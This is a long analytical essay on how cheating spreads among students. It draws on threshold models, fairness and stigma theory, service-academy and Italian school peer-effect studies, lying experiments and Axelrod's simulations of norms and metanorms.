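Students respond to how much cheating they think is happening, so cheating can become common in a class even if nobody in it would cheat regardless of what others did. If the five unconditional cheaters in the same class were replaced by students who never cheat, and everyone then heard a false rumour of cheating on the last exam, cheating could still spread.

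| Share of the class rumoured to have cheated | Share who cheat in the next exam |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | None |
| 5% | 10% |
| 15% | 30% |
| 35% | 70% |

The rumours in the last three rows are false when they start, but within one exam more students are cheating than the rumours claimed. If students then learn the true figure, they have no reason to stop, because 10%, 30% and 70% are all equilibria in this class. An honest announcement of how many people are cheating would have prevented the collapse if made beforehand, but afterwards it would confirm the students' suspicions.

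A mild but constant exaggeration can have the same effect. In the class with four unconditional cheaters, suppose everyone overestimates cheating by a quarter. Four cheaters look like five, which is enough for ten students to join. The 14 then look like 17 or 18, so 20 more join, and the 34 look like more than 42, so the last 40 join.

Secrecy can keep cheating from spreading. If classmates notice only four of five unconditional cheaters, the number of cheaters stays at five, although the ten students with the lowest thresholds would cheat if they knew the truth. Granovetter calls a similar case "pluralistic ignorance", a term he takes from the sociologist Robert Merton. People who have adopted a new practice keep quiet about it, so others who would follow them don't realise that their thresholds have been passed. This ignorance can help an honour code, so a college has reason to be careful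 about how it publicises cheating. A well-meant warning that cheating is widespread could lead students to cheat who would not have done so while it stayed hidden.

Widespread cheating is also poor evidence that students approve of it. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think breaking the law was right, or even particularly want to do it, but none could admit this to the group without losing status. In a class with 75 cheaters, 70 of them may likewise think cheating is wrong and wish the others would stop.

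### How one selfish player can stop everyone contributing

Thresholds describe when people change their behaviour, but not why. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999) derived something similar from the assumption that many people dislike unfairness. They studied a public-goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. Every unit in the pot pays *a* units to every player, including those who contributed nothing. Each player loses money by contributing, because *a* is less than 1, but the group gains.

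With four players, 10 units each and *a* = 0.4, everyone gets 16 if all contribute everything and 10 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps his money while the other three contribute everything, he gets 22 and they get 12 each.

Honest work in a college is similar in some ways, since it costs the student effort but protects the value of everyone's degree.

In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, people feel guilt when they are ahead of others and envy when they are behind. Both feelings grow with the size of the gap, averaged over all the other players, and envy is at least as strong as guilt. Suppose a contributor feels 0.9 of each for every unit of difference. If everyone else contributes and she gives one unit less, she gains 0.6 in money but feels 0.9 of guilt, because she is now one unit ahead of all three others. This leaves her 0.3 worse off overall, so she keeps contributing.

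Now suppose one of the other players is selfish and contributes nothing. If a contributor gives one unit less, she still gains 0.6. She now moves ahead of only two players, which takes away 0.6, and she narrows the gap to the selfish player, which reduces her envy by 0.3. Her net gain is 0.3, so she cuts her contribution. The other two contributors reason the same way, and all three stop contributing. They end up with 10 each, down from the 12 they got while they tolerated the free rider.

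The general condition is:

*if k ÷ (n − 1) > a ÷ 2, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes*

Here *n* is the number of players and *k* the number who would contribute nothing whatever the others did. The a ÷ 2 comes from the most guilt-prone contributor the theory allows, whose guilt and envy are both almost 1. If a share *x* of the other players contribute nothing, giving one unit less gains her 1 − *a* in money, reduces her envy by *x* and increases her guilt by 1 − *x*. Her net gain is 2*x* − *a*, so once *x* is more than half of *a*, even she stops contributing, and so does everyone else.

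In the four-player game, one selfish player is enough, because that player is one of the three people each other player faces, and a third is more than 0.2. In a group of 100, it takes five selfish players if *a* is 0.1 and 20 if *a* is 0.4. When each contribution benefits the other players less, a smaller selfish minority can lead the whole group to stop contributing.

But "selfish" here means anyone whose guilt plus *a* is less than 1, which covers a lot of people. When *a* is 0.4, it includes people with guilt of 0.5, who in a two-player game would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone poorer. When *a* is 0.1, it includes everyone with guilt below 0.9. So the case of five selfish players in 100 requires the other 95 to have extraordinarily strong consciences. It proves that a small minority can undo even such a group, but few real groups are like that.

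In the repeated public-goods games that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. Some of them were presumably selfish from the start, and others had given up on cooperating. The last round alone doesn't distinguish the two groups, so these experiments don't show how small the selfish minority usually is.

As in the class of 100, removing the selfish players would not be enough to bring contributions back. If everyone else gives nothing, a person who contributes one unit loses 0.6 and falls behind all the others, however fair-minded she is. Without the selfish players, there may be an equilibrium in which people contribute, but there is still one in which nobody does.

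### A few who punish can keep the rest honest

*The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) describes how cooperation in these games breaks down. People who play once typically contribute 40% to 60% of their money, but over ten rounds contributions fall to low levels. Many players give more when they expect others to give more, but a little less than they expect from the others. In the paper's illustration, players who expect contributions of 80% give 50% on average. Disappointed, they then expect 50% and give about 30%, and contributions keep falling. This can happen without anyone becoming less generous, because players are correcting expectations that were too high.

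Conversely, according to the same review, a few people willing to punish free riders at their own expense can make a selfish majority cooperate, provided they can target the free riders. In an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter with four players and *a* = 0.4, most players contributed almost nothing in the final round when they could not punish. When the same people could pay to reduce each other's earnings, about 80% contributed everything.

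Punishment makes the difference because players can aim it at the free rider. In the game without punishment, a player who resents a free rider can only stop contributing, which also hurts the other contributors. Similarly, a student who responds to cheating by cheating hurts her honest classmates, but under an honour code she can report the cheater instead.

Fehr and Schmidt show that one enforcer can be enough. She must care enough about fairness to contribute when others do, and her envy must be strong enough to make punishing worth the cost. If she is the only enforcer, she will punish when

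*cost of taking one unit from the free rider < envy ÷ [(n − 1) × (1 + envy)]*

In a group of four players, an enforcer with an envy of 4 will pay up to about 27 cents to take a dollar from a free rider. In a class of sixty, she will pay only up to about 1.4 cents, because she compares herself with 59 people and bringing down one of them does little for her sense of fairness. One enforcer can therefore keep a large class honest only if punishing costs her almost nothing.

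A student court can let a witness punish a cheater while losing much less than the cheater does. The witness gives up some time and perhaps a friendship, while the cheater may lose a year. But that helps only if witnesses come forward. People in experiments will often punish on behalf of somebody else. Fehr and Fischbacher cite one in which 55% of bystanders paid to punish a person who had given a stranger less than half of a sum of money. However, those bystanders didn't know the offender and wouldn't have to share a classroom with him afterwards.

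Even when players can punish each other, there is still an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Fehr and Schmidt think players will avoid it, because full contribution is the obvious outcome to aim for when it is fair and leaves everyone better off. That is plausible for strangers starting a new game, but less so for a class with years of cheating behind it, where the obvious expectation is that the cheating will continue.

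### Stigma falls fastest where hardened cheaters are rare

People also avoid cheating because others would think badly of them. In *When is Trust Robust?*, Anderlini, Samuelson and Terlizzese (2024) find that when this stigma depends on how many people cheat, an honest norm can, surprisingly, collapse more easily in a community with fewer unconditional cheaters.

In their model, one person decides how much to entrust to another, who can share the proceeds fairly or take everything. A fraction *q* of people are "scoundrels", the model's unconditional cheaters. The rest cheat only when the gain outweighs their guilt and the stigma. Their guilt varies with the occasion, because people forgive themselves more easily when they have a pressing reason. Onlookers will forgive a pressing reason too, but they can't see who had one. They have to judge how likely it is that a cheater is a scoundrel,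 and stigma is proportional to that probability:

*stigma = θ × q ÷ [q + (1 − q) × s]*

Here *s* is the share of non-scoundrels who cheat, and θ is the stigma when only scoundrels cheat. In a class of 100 with five scoundrels, if *s* is 5%, about five of the other 95 students cheat. About half the cheaters are then scoundrels, so anyone caught has roughly an even chance of being one. With 20 scoundrels and the same *s*, only four other students cheat, so 20 of the 24 cheaters are scoundrels and being caught still looks very bad.

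| Share of the others who cheat | Stigma if 1% are scoundrels | If 5% are | If 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% of its maximum | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 83% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% | 56% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 33% |

The stigma of cheating falls by half once there are as many ordinary cheaters as scoundrels. If scoundrels are rare, a few ordinary cheaters are enough to halve it. Each of them makes cheating less shameful for the next, so a small increase in cheating, or just in how common people believe it is, can cause the norm against cheating to start collapsing.

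The table also shows why the bad equilibrium is more stable when scoundrels are rare. If cheating among the others drops from 50% to 20% in a community with 1% scoundrels, stigma rises only from 2% to 5% of its maximum, which will deter hardly anyone. With 20% scoundrels, the same drop raises stigma from 33% to 56%.

When θ is 2 and 1% of the population are scoundrels, the model's tipping point is about 1% of ordinary people. If people come to believe that more than this share are cheating, the community moves to a bad equilibrium in which 48% of ordinary people cheat. With 5% scoundrels, the tipping point is 7%, and 38% of ordinary people cheat in the bad equilibrium. Once more than about 8% are scoundrels, the bad equilibrium disappears. With no scoundrels, it is the only stable equilibrium, and half the population cheats.

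A community stuck in the bad equilibrium might therefore benefit from more scoundrels. When θ is 1.5, adding scoundrels reduces total cheating from 50% of the population to about 28%, because the number of ordinary people who cheat falls by more than the number of scoundrels rises. Once scoundrels reach roughly 12% of the population, only they still cheat.

Anderlini and colleagues also consider newcomers from a place where cheating is normal. With θ at 2 and 5% scoundrels, the honest norm collapses when newcomers make up 11.8% of the population. Cheating declines slightly at first, because the newcomers meet honest people and begin to adapt. But the original members also adapt, because they now meet more cheating than they were used to, and total cheating eventually rises. A college that admitted many students from schools where everyone cheated could mistake the early decline for success.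 The economists expect that a community could absorb more newcomers if they arrived slowly.

The result assumes that people condemn cheating for what it reveals about the cheater's character. If students instead condemn the act itself, regardless of who does it or why, an extra cheater doesn't make the next one look better. The result also assumes that onlookers can't tell who is a scoundrel but know roughly how many scoundrels there are. Finally, stigma must be strong enough, because if θ is below 1, the model has only one equilibrium, in which some ordinary people always cheat.

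People in the model entrust less to each other when they expect cheating, whereas an exam offers much the same temptation whatever students believe. This difference matters less. If the temptation is fixed at 1 and θ at 2, the tipping point is still about 1% with 1% scoundrels and 6% with 5% scoundrels. The bad equilibria become much worse, with 98% and 89% of ordinary students cheating, respectively. With 20% scoundrels, there is still no bad equilibrium.

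The model's most doubtful assumption when applied to an exam is that scoundrels affect other people's willingness to cheat only through stigma. When the exam is graded on a curve, they also take places from honest students, who may cheat to win them back. That is why a fifth unconditional cheater made honesty collapse in the class of 100, whereas in this model he would have helped to protect it. A few notorious cheaters may do some good by making cheating look contemptible if students hold back mainly out of shame, but they do harm if students cheat mainly to keep up. A college would need to know which motive was stronger before drawing any lesson from the paradox, and would find it hard to justify keeping scoundrels as a deterrent.

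### When there are more cheaters than the court can handle

Formal punishment, like stigma, can weaken as cheating spreads. Granovetter notes that a rioter is less likely to be arrested in a bigger riot. In *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime*, the economist Sah (1991) models people who judge their chance of punishment mainly from their own experience and their acquaintances', so past crime affects present choices, and two groups in similar circumstances can have different crime rates. Earlier theories had usually treated the chance of punishment as fixed and known to all.

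One way a few cheaters can change a whole community is by overloading its student court. In a hypothetical example, a court can hear 12 cases a year, about as many as Princeton's did between 2014 and 2017. Witnesses report one cheater in ten, every hearing ends in a conviction, and each conviction lowers the student's payoff by 6 on the scale used for the two-student exam.

| Cheaters in a year | Reports | Hearings | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty |
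|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 120 | 12 | 12 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 240 | 24 | 12 | 5% | 0.3 |
| 600 | 60 | 12 | 2% | 0.12 |

With fewer than 144 cheaters a year, this court keeps the expected penalty above the 0.5 needed in the two-student exam. The rules, the penalty and the witnesses are the same in every row, so a college could have either little cheating or a great deal of it under the same code.

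Neither situation requires anyone who would cheat no matter what. After one bad year, students hear that most cheaters got away with it, more of them cheat, and the risk of being caught drops further. A college can break the cycle by adding hearings or letting instructors settle minor cases. But a court run by student volunteers may be slow to expand, and students will need time to notice that the risk has risen.

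### When does a small minority sustain a bad equilibrium?

A small minority sustains a bad equilibrium if other people would stop cheating once the minority had gone. In the class of 100 they don't: 70 conditional cheaters remain and none of them needs more than 35. For the claim to be true, the conditional cheaters must be too few to keep each other going. If *C* is the share of the class who are cheating conditionally, *m* the share who cheat unconditionally, and *T* the highest threshold among the conditional cheaters, the condition is:

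*C < T ≤ C + m*

People can sustain a bad norm without having started it. Suppose the 40 most reluctant cheaters in the class had a threshold of 72% instead of 35%. The five could not have drawn them in, but a rumour that three-quarters of the class was cheating could have. Once all 75 were cheating, the norm would depend on the five. Without their cheating, the share would fall to 70%, too low for the 40, who would stop, and cheating would settle at 30%.

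The extreme case is Granovetter's crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, assuming people go home when too few others remain. If the instigator is removed after all 100 have joined, the person with threshold 99 sees only 98 other rioters and leaves. The person with threshold 98 then sees 97 and leaves too, and so on until nobody remains. Removing one person ends the whole riot because each departure leaves someone else with one fewer fellow rioter than they need to stay.

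The condition gets harder to meet as the minority shrinks. If 5% cheat unconditionally, *T* must fall within a band 5 percentage points wide, and if 1% do, the band is only 1 point wide. A very small minority can therefore sustain widespread cheating only where the majority is on the verge of stopping. The exception is when the court is overloaded. A few blatant offenders could then take up most of its hearings and so protect everyone else, as long as new offenders replaced those it suspended.

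A minority can more easily prevent a return to honesty. If a dean persuaded all 70 conditional cheaters in the original class to be honest for one exam while the other five kept cheating, 75 students would be cheating again three exams later. A minority can do this only if its share of the class reaches the lowest threshold and each group that joins is large enough to bring in the next. For honesty to last, the college would have to remove or deter the five and also convince the other 70 that their classmates had stopped cheating.

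## How much does cheating spread from student to student?

The best estimate comes from the US service academies, where each new cheater seems to have led to about two others in the long run. At that rate, a small amount of cheating could triple without necessarily becoming widespread. The estimate is uncertain because researchers can rarely observe one student influencing another.

### Why influence is hard to measure

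Students who cheat tend to have friends who cheat, but they may not have learned to cheat from those friends. People choose friends who resemble them, and a student who wants old exam papers may join a fraternity known for collecting them. Friends also influence each other, so if two roommates both cheat, a survey can't show which of them started it or whether each encouraged the other.

Shared conditions can also look like influence between students. A whole class may cheat because the teacher is careless or breaks the rules too. *When Teachers Break the Rules* (Lavy and Shayo, 2026) found that when teachers systematically inflated grades, students in socially mixed communities cheated more, but those in homogeneous communities cheated less, perhaps to repay the teachers' generosity. In either case, classmates' cheating would rise or fall together even if they had no effect on each other.

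Asking students about their classmates doesn't show whether cheating spreads between them. In *Students' Perceptions of Self and Peers Predict Self-Reports of Cheating*, students' views of their classmates predicted how much cheating they admitted. Those who thought cheating was common may have cheated because they believed others did, or they may have assumed that everyone else behaved as they did. McCabe and Treviño's finding that perceived peer behaviour is the strongest influence on cheating has the same weakness.

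### The service academies

In *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008) tried to isolate peer influence using a survey of graduates of the US military, naval and air force academies. Between 1986 and 2005, Malmstrom posted more than 4,900 anonymous questionnaires, and 2,060 graduates from the classes of 1959 to 2002 replied. Of these, 16.7% admitted breaking the academic part of their academy's honour code, and 52.6% admitted cheating in high school.

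The answers about high school helped to establish the direction of influence. A cadet's behaviour at the academy can't have affected whether his classmates cheated in high school. So if cadets cheat more when more of their classmates cheated in high school, the influence probably runs from the classmates to the cadet. The share of classmates who had cheated in high school ranged from 26% to 73%.

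Honest applicants might still have preferred one academy to another. But most needed a nomination from a member of Congress, who had only a few places to fill, so the academy they attended depended partly on that year's vacancies. Carrell and colleagues also checked whether cadets who had cheated at school tended to have classmates who had done the same. They found this pattern in the classes up to 1974, which suggests that the academies were attracting different kinds of student. In later classes the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. The peer effect remained when the researchers analysed the later classes alone and also allowed for lasting differences between academies and separate trends at each.

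Suppose an academy admits 100 people who cheated at school instead of 100 who didn't. On these estimates, it would have 33 to 47 more cheaters. About 13 of the extra cheaters would be among those 100 people, since people who cheated at school are more likely to cheat again. The other 20 to 34 would be classmates who would otherwise have been honest.

Carrell and colleagues also estimated the influence of people who cheat at the academy itself, whatever they did at school. They divided one effect of classmates' school cheating by another:

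*influence of a current cheater = effect on a cadet's own cheating ÷ effect on the classmates' cheating at the academy*

Without allowing for changes over time, this is 0.349 ÷ 0.468, or about 0.75 extra cheaters for each current one. Allowing for them, it is 0.199 ÷ 0.326, or about 0.61. The method assumes that classmates' school histories matter only because they lead to cheating at the academy. The assumption fails if someone who cheated at school is now honest but tells his roommates that everyone used to cheat. Both calculations use the same pattern in the data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

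Weaker students seem to have been easier to influence. Classmates who had cheated often at school had almost no effect on cadets who graduated in the top quarter of their class, but a large effect on those in the bottom quarter. We would expect this if conditional cheaters are mostly people who need the marks. The evidence gives less support to the idea that frequent cheaters are responsible for most of the spread. They appeared far more influential than occasional cheaters in a simple comparison, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for changes over time.

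### From one cheater to three

Let *b* be the number of extra cheaters that one cheater creates directly. Each of those creates *b* more, and so on. The total, including the first cheater, is:

*1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − b)*

If *b* is two-thirds, the first cheater leads to 0.67 others, who lead to 0.44 more, then 0.30 more, and the total approaches three. This is the social multiplier, the total change in cheating across a group divided by the change that started it. Carrell and colleagues write that one cheater creates roughly three new ones, but their formula includes the first cheater, so the number of new ones is about two.

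The multiplier is very sensitive to *b*, especially when *b* is high. Raising *b* from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the multiplier from 2.5 to 3.3, but raising *b* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5 to 10. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Estimate | *b* | Range for *b* | Multiplier | Range for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, no allowance for changes over time | 0.75 | 0.61–0.88 | 3.9 | 2.6–8.3 |
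| All classes, allowing for changes over time | 0.61 | 0.39–0.83 | 2.6 | 1.6–5.9 |
| Classes from 1975, allowing for changes over time and test scores | 0.67 | 0.47–0.88 | 3.1 | 1.9–8.3 |

"About three" is therefore a rough middle value. Carrell and colleagues regard it as a long-run upper bound, because cheating would have to spread through endless rounds to reach it. If *b* is 0.61 and there is time for only two rounds before the first cheater graduates, the total is 1 + 0.61 + 0.37, or about two.

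A multiplier of this size would mean that a pledge could reduce cheating more across a whole college than in the pledge experiments, which mostly tested people who could not see what others did. The lower estimate of a pledge's effect implied a fall of about six points in serious exam cheating. If everyone at a college signed, and each student who became honest influenced others, a multiplier of 2.6 to 3 would turn that into a fall of 15 to 18 points, which is most of the 22-point gap between colleges with traditional codes and those without. This calculation assumes that a multiplier from military academies applies to civilian colleges, and that students can tell when their classmates become more honest.

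### Who answered, and who counted as a peer

Only 42% of the graduates replied, and the best students were the most likely to do so. About 35% of respondents said they had graduated in the top quarter of their class and 16% in the bottom quarter, where cheating was more common (23%, compared with 13% in the top quarter). When Carrell and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, the estimated effect of classmates who had cheated at school rose from 0.20 to 0.36. They took this as reassurance that they had not exaggerated the effect, but such a large change means the result depends a good deal on who replied. Reweighting also can't correct the estimate if, within each quarter, cheaters were less willing to reply than honest graduates.

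The survey left out everyone who did not graduate, including expelled cheaters. At one academy, only 1.4% of students between 1955 and 1994 were expelled or resigned over honour offences, so their absence probably has little effect on the overall cheating rate. But some of them may have been unusually influential, and the survey would have included the classmates they influenced but not them.

Carrell and colleagues checked in two ways whether survey respondents were honest and remembered accurately. At one academy, the number of honour cases rose and fell with the number of cheaters implied by the survey, at roughly one case for every three admitted cheaters. Malmstrom also resurveyed earlier classes in 2004, and the rate of admitted cheating had not changed significantly in 28 of 30 groups.

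Neither check rules out the possibility that some classes were more candid than others. Graduates of an unusually frank class would admit more cheating both at school and at the academy, which would look like influence even if students had not influenced one another. The researchers acknowledge that relying on self-reports for both is a weakness.

Faulty memories can cause a similar problem. If people misremember whether they cheated at school, their answers will predict their later behaviour poorly. The average for their class will predict it better, because individual errors partly cancel out. The analysis may then attribute to classmates an effect that comes from a person's own past. If classmates had no influence on each other, error would have to account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in individual answers to produce a multiplier of three. That much error seems unlikely, but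 a smaller amount would still inflate the estimate.

The definition of a peer was crude too. To make graduates more willing to answer, Malmstrom asked only which four-year band they graduated in, such as 1959 to 1962. This counts the classes of 1959 and 1962 as peers, though they shared only one year at the academy, but not the classes of 1962 and 1963, which shared three. So the study measures the culture of an academy over a period, and could miss strong influence within a group of friends. The bands also leave just 33 groups to compare, eleven from each academy.

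Peer influence may be weaker or stronger at other colleges. Service academies teach teamwork, which could make cadets more responsive to each other, but they also select people for leadership, and such people may be harder to sway.

### Copying in Italian schools

Italy's national school tests provided a much larger randomised experiment. Lucifora and Tonello (2013), in *Students' Cheating as a Social Interaction*, analysed the scores of 522,655 sixth-graders in 26,707 classes. The testing agency had sent outside inspectors to about 8% of the classes, chosen at random, to watch the students and compute their scores. Students in the other classes had more opportunity to cheat.

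Lucifora and Tonello looked for copying in the spread of scores. When classmates share answers, their scores become more alike, while differences between classes may grow. In the language test, the variance within classes was 193 with an inspector and 183 without, and the variance between classes was 42 with an inspector and 48 without. From the variances, they estimated a multiplier of about 2.0 to 2.1 in language and 2.3 in mathematics, which corresponds to a *b* of between 0.51 and 0.57.

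These estimates are less certain than the huge sample suggests. The squared multiplier should equal the change in variance between classes divided by the change in variance within them, so the two variances should rise or fall together. In the raw figures they move in opposite directions, so the result must depend heavily on adjustments such as the one for class size. In a separate check, the researchers got lower estimates, which are probably safer. They used differences in class size to estimate the multiplier and compared classes only within the same school district. Without inspectors, the multiplier was about 1.8 in mathematics and 1.4 in language. With inspectors, they could not distinguish it from 1, which would mean no amplification.

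There also seems to have been little cheating overall in this age group. On average, classes without an inspector scored only 0.6 points higher in mathematics and 0.1 points higher in language.

Teachers may have done some of the cheating. In the published version, *Cheating and social interactions* (2015), Lucifora and Tonello report a multiplier of about two and find that cheating occurs mainly when teachers neglect their supervision. In *Monitoring and Sanctioning Cheating at School* (2020), they add that inspectors deter cheating after the test as well as during it. Students have handed in their papers by then, so the later cheating is more likely to come from teachers improving answers while marking. That would make scores within a class correlated even if no student influenced another.

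Answers can also spread without any change in norms. *Do students cheat?* studies a university that assigns students to classes at random, and tests whether later classes do better on a quiz when teachers reuse the questions. Better results would suggest that somebody had passed the questions on, but the students who received them may already have been willing to cheat and only lacked the opportunity.

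### Learning that other people lie

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of knowing how others behave by removing the risk of punishment and the opportunity to copy. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, had 466 people throw a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. The researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but they could estimate how many there were from the excess of high numbers. People who then learned how much others had lied later lied more than people who weren't told.

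Rauhut (2013), in *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, found a weaker overall effect. He divided 240 students in Zurich into groups of ten. They threw a die twelve times in each of four paid rounds, with payment based on one of the throws. Some guessed what the rest of their group had reported and then saw the actual figures, while others only guessed. On average, seeing the figures increased lying only slightly, and the increase could have been chance.

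Rauhut then separated people who had guessed too low from those who had guessed too high.

| Estimated share of liars | Never saw the figures | Saw the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Those who underestimated others' lying | 12.7% | 25.6% |
| Those who overestimated it | 56.3% | 21.8% |

This looks like strong evidence that people adjust their behaviour in both directions when they learn what others do. If so, telling a group how much cheating there really is would do harm if the group is too trusting and good if it is too suspicious. Students may well be too suspicious. In a University of Chicago survey reported by KQED, 60% of students said they used AI tools and 90% thought the average student did, although some of that gap may come from students hiding their own use.

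But Rauhut did not assign people to the two rows at random, and he sorted them again in each round. Liars who had seen no figures tended to assume that others lied too, which put them among the overestimators. Once people had seen the figures, their next guess depended less on their own habits, so honest people and liars may have been spread more evenly across the two rows. The rates could then converge without anyone changing their behaviour. The totals are consistent with this. Between 72% and 84% of those who saw no figures underestimated lying, which puts the overall share of liars among them at 20% to 25%, about the same as among those who saw the figures. Sorting people by their first guess, before they had seen any figures, would have been a better test.

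### A group that pays for its liars

In these die games, lying costs only the experimenter money, but cheating at a college can devalue everybody's degree. Jiang and Villeval (2022), in *Dishonesty as a Collective-Risk Social Dilemma*, built a similar shared loss into a die game. In each of 20 rounds, people in groups of three or six threw a die three times and earned five tokens for every point they reported. If the group's average report exceeded 4, there was a 60% chance that all its members would lose their earnings for the round. Honest reports average 3.5, so a group could lie only a little before risking its earnings.

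The game has at least two equilibria if players care only about tokens. If everyone reports an average of exactly 4, each player earns 60 tokens without risk. A player who reported three sixes instead would have only a 40% chance of earning 90, or 36 on average. If everyone reports sixes, each player also earns 36 on average. If one player then cuts back to an average of 4, the group is still over the limit, and her expected earnings fall to 24.

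More than 80% of participants earned less than they would have if everyone had been honest. In groups of three, between 29% and 42% of players reported numbers so high over 60 throws that they were very unlikely to be due to luck. In groups of six, about 50% did. Players did not lie less after losing a round's earnings, and some may have lied more to recover what they had lost. Encouraging people to think of themselves as members of a group made little difference.

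Conscience still had some effect. When Jiang and Villeval let people choose a number without throwing a die, so that claiming a high one was greedy but not a lie, people claimed higher numbers and groups lost their earnings more often. The smaller groups may have done better because each member felt more responsible for the result, or because three people can coordinate more easily than six. An exam room with sixty students would have neither advantage.

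The experiment shows how people can keep lying even when it leaves nearly all of them worse off. It is weaker evidence that lying spread from player to player, since many players may have been greedy from the start.

### Amplification or tipping?

A multiplier of three with *b* below one gives a single equilibrium. Take the 16.7% of academy graduates who admitted cheating, and suppose that *b* is two-thirds. A third of that rate, about 5.6%, is then the cheating that would happen without any influence, and the rest comes from students following each other:

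*share cheating next time = 5.6% + ⅔ × share cheating now*

Suppose a false rumour convinces everyone that half the class is cheating. In the next exam 39% cheat, then 32%, then 27%, and the rate drifts back towards 16.7%, so the rumour has no lasting effect. But in the class of 100 with different thresholds, a rumour that 35% were cheating could leave 70 students cheating permanently.

The two accounts also differ on what keeps cheating going. Under pure amplification, cheating depends on the minority who started it. Five unconditional cheaters in a class of 100 lead to about 15 cheaters in all, and the other ten gradually stop once the five leave. In the threshold example, the same five lead to 75 cheaters, and the other 70 keep cheating after the five leave.

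The academy data can't show which of these accounts is right, because Carrell and colleagues fitted a straight line, which can miss the sudden jumps that cause tipping. The class of 100 without its unconditional cheaters has four equilibria. Nobody in it cheats if everyone expects no cheating, and 70 cheat if everyone expects all their classmates to. A straight line between those two points has a slope of 0.7, which implies a multiplier of 3.3 and only one equilibrium, in which nobody cheats. Lucifora and Tonello also assume a straight-line relationship, so their model has a single equilibrium whatever the data look like.

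Tipping would also split similar colleges into two clusters, one with little cheating and one with a lot, and cheating would stay high after its original cause had gone. In Stanford's surveys, cheating seems to have fallen again after 1976. This is slight evidence against a permanent trap, though an outside influence could have lowered cheating even after the community had tipped. Jiang and Villeval come closest to testing for tipping, because their game has a good equilibrium and a bad one. But a general slide into lying isn't enough to show tipping; groups that began almost equally honest would have to end up far apart.

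The evidence therefore supports amplification, probably by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and leaves tipping possible but unproven. A college that broke up a cheating ring could learn more by measuring cheating among the remaining students over the next few terms. If their cheating faded, the ring had been sustaining it, but if it continued at the same level and nothing else was encouraging it, the students were now sustaining it themselves.

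## Why do students so rarely report each other?

A student who reports a cheater bears nearly all the burden, while the whole class shares the benefit. She may lose friends, spend evenings in interviews and a hearing, and have to sit in a seminar with the person she accused. Her classmates get a fairer ranking and a more credible degree whether or not they helped. An honest student who keeps quiet is therefore free riding on those who do the difficult work of getting rule-breakers punished. This is called second-order free riding because the cheater is already free riding on other students' honesty.

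Suppose a report would cost a witness 1 and give each of 60 students in the class a benefit of 0.1. The class would gain 6 in total, but the witness would gain only 0.1, so she says nothing. A duty to report adds a penalty for silence. If she cares only about these costs and benefits, she will report when

*cost of reporting < her share of the benefit + chance that someone discovers her silence × penalty for silence*

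If there is a 50% chance that someone finds out she kept quiet, a penalty of just over 1.8 is enough. If the chance is 1%, the penalty has to be more than 90, or 90 times the burden of reporting. A duty to report therefore works only if others can tell who kept quiet.

Extra witnesses may not make a report more likely. Suppose a cheater has lowered several witnesses' grades, so that a report is worth 2 to each of them, whoever makes it, and the one who reports still loses 1. Any of them would report if she were the only witness, but each would prefer somebody else to do it. If they can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, two witnesses will each keep quiet half the time, which leaves a 25% chance that nobody reports. Ten witnesses will each keep quiet about 93% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports rises to 46%.

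### Axelrod's two games

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used computer simulations to test whether punishing silent witnesses could solve this problem. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, describe his models in detail and rerun them.

His norms game has 20 players. In each round, every player gets one opportunity to cheat and knows how likely each of the others is to see it. This probability, *S*, is a random number between 0 and 1. Each player has levels of boldness and vengefulness, also between 0 and 1. Players cheat if their boldness is higher than *S*. When they see someone else cheat, they punish the cheater with a probability equal to their vengefulness.

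| Event | Effect on the person who acts | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| A player cheats | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| A player punishes a cheater | −2 | −9 for the cheater |
| A player punishes a silent witness (second game only) | −2 | −9 for the silent witness |

If everyone is honest, everyone scores 0. If everyone cheats and nobody punishes, each player gains 3 and loses 19, for a score of −16 per round.

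After four rounds, each player who has done much better than average leaves two copies in the next generation, and each player who has done much worse leaves none. Small random changes introduce new strategies. The copying can represent people imitating whatever seems to work.

While many players are vengeful, cheaters can expect to lose points, because a cheater gains 3 points but loses 171 if all the others see and punish it. Boldness therefore falls. But a player who punishes loses 2 points each time, while the protection is shared equally by everyone, so players who let cheaters off do better than those who punish. Vengefulness then falls too, and once it is low enough, bold players do better again. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a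 million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

Axelrod's second game adds a metanorm, a norm about enforcing a norm. Players can now punish anyone who saw a cheater and did nothing. The chance that another player notices this silence is again *S*, and a player who is vengeful towards cheaters is equally vengeful towards silent witnesses. Axelrod also ran this game five times, and the norm of honesty took hold every time. A duty to report relies on the same idea, that witnesses will act if silence is risky.

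### Why the result didn't last

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game for longer than Axelrod had. Like him, they found that the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

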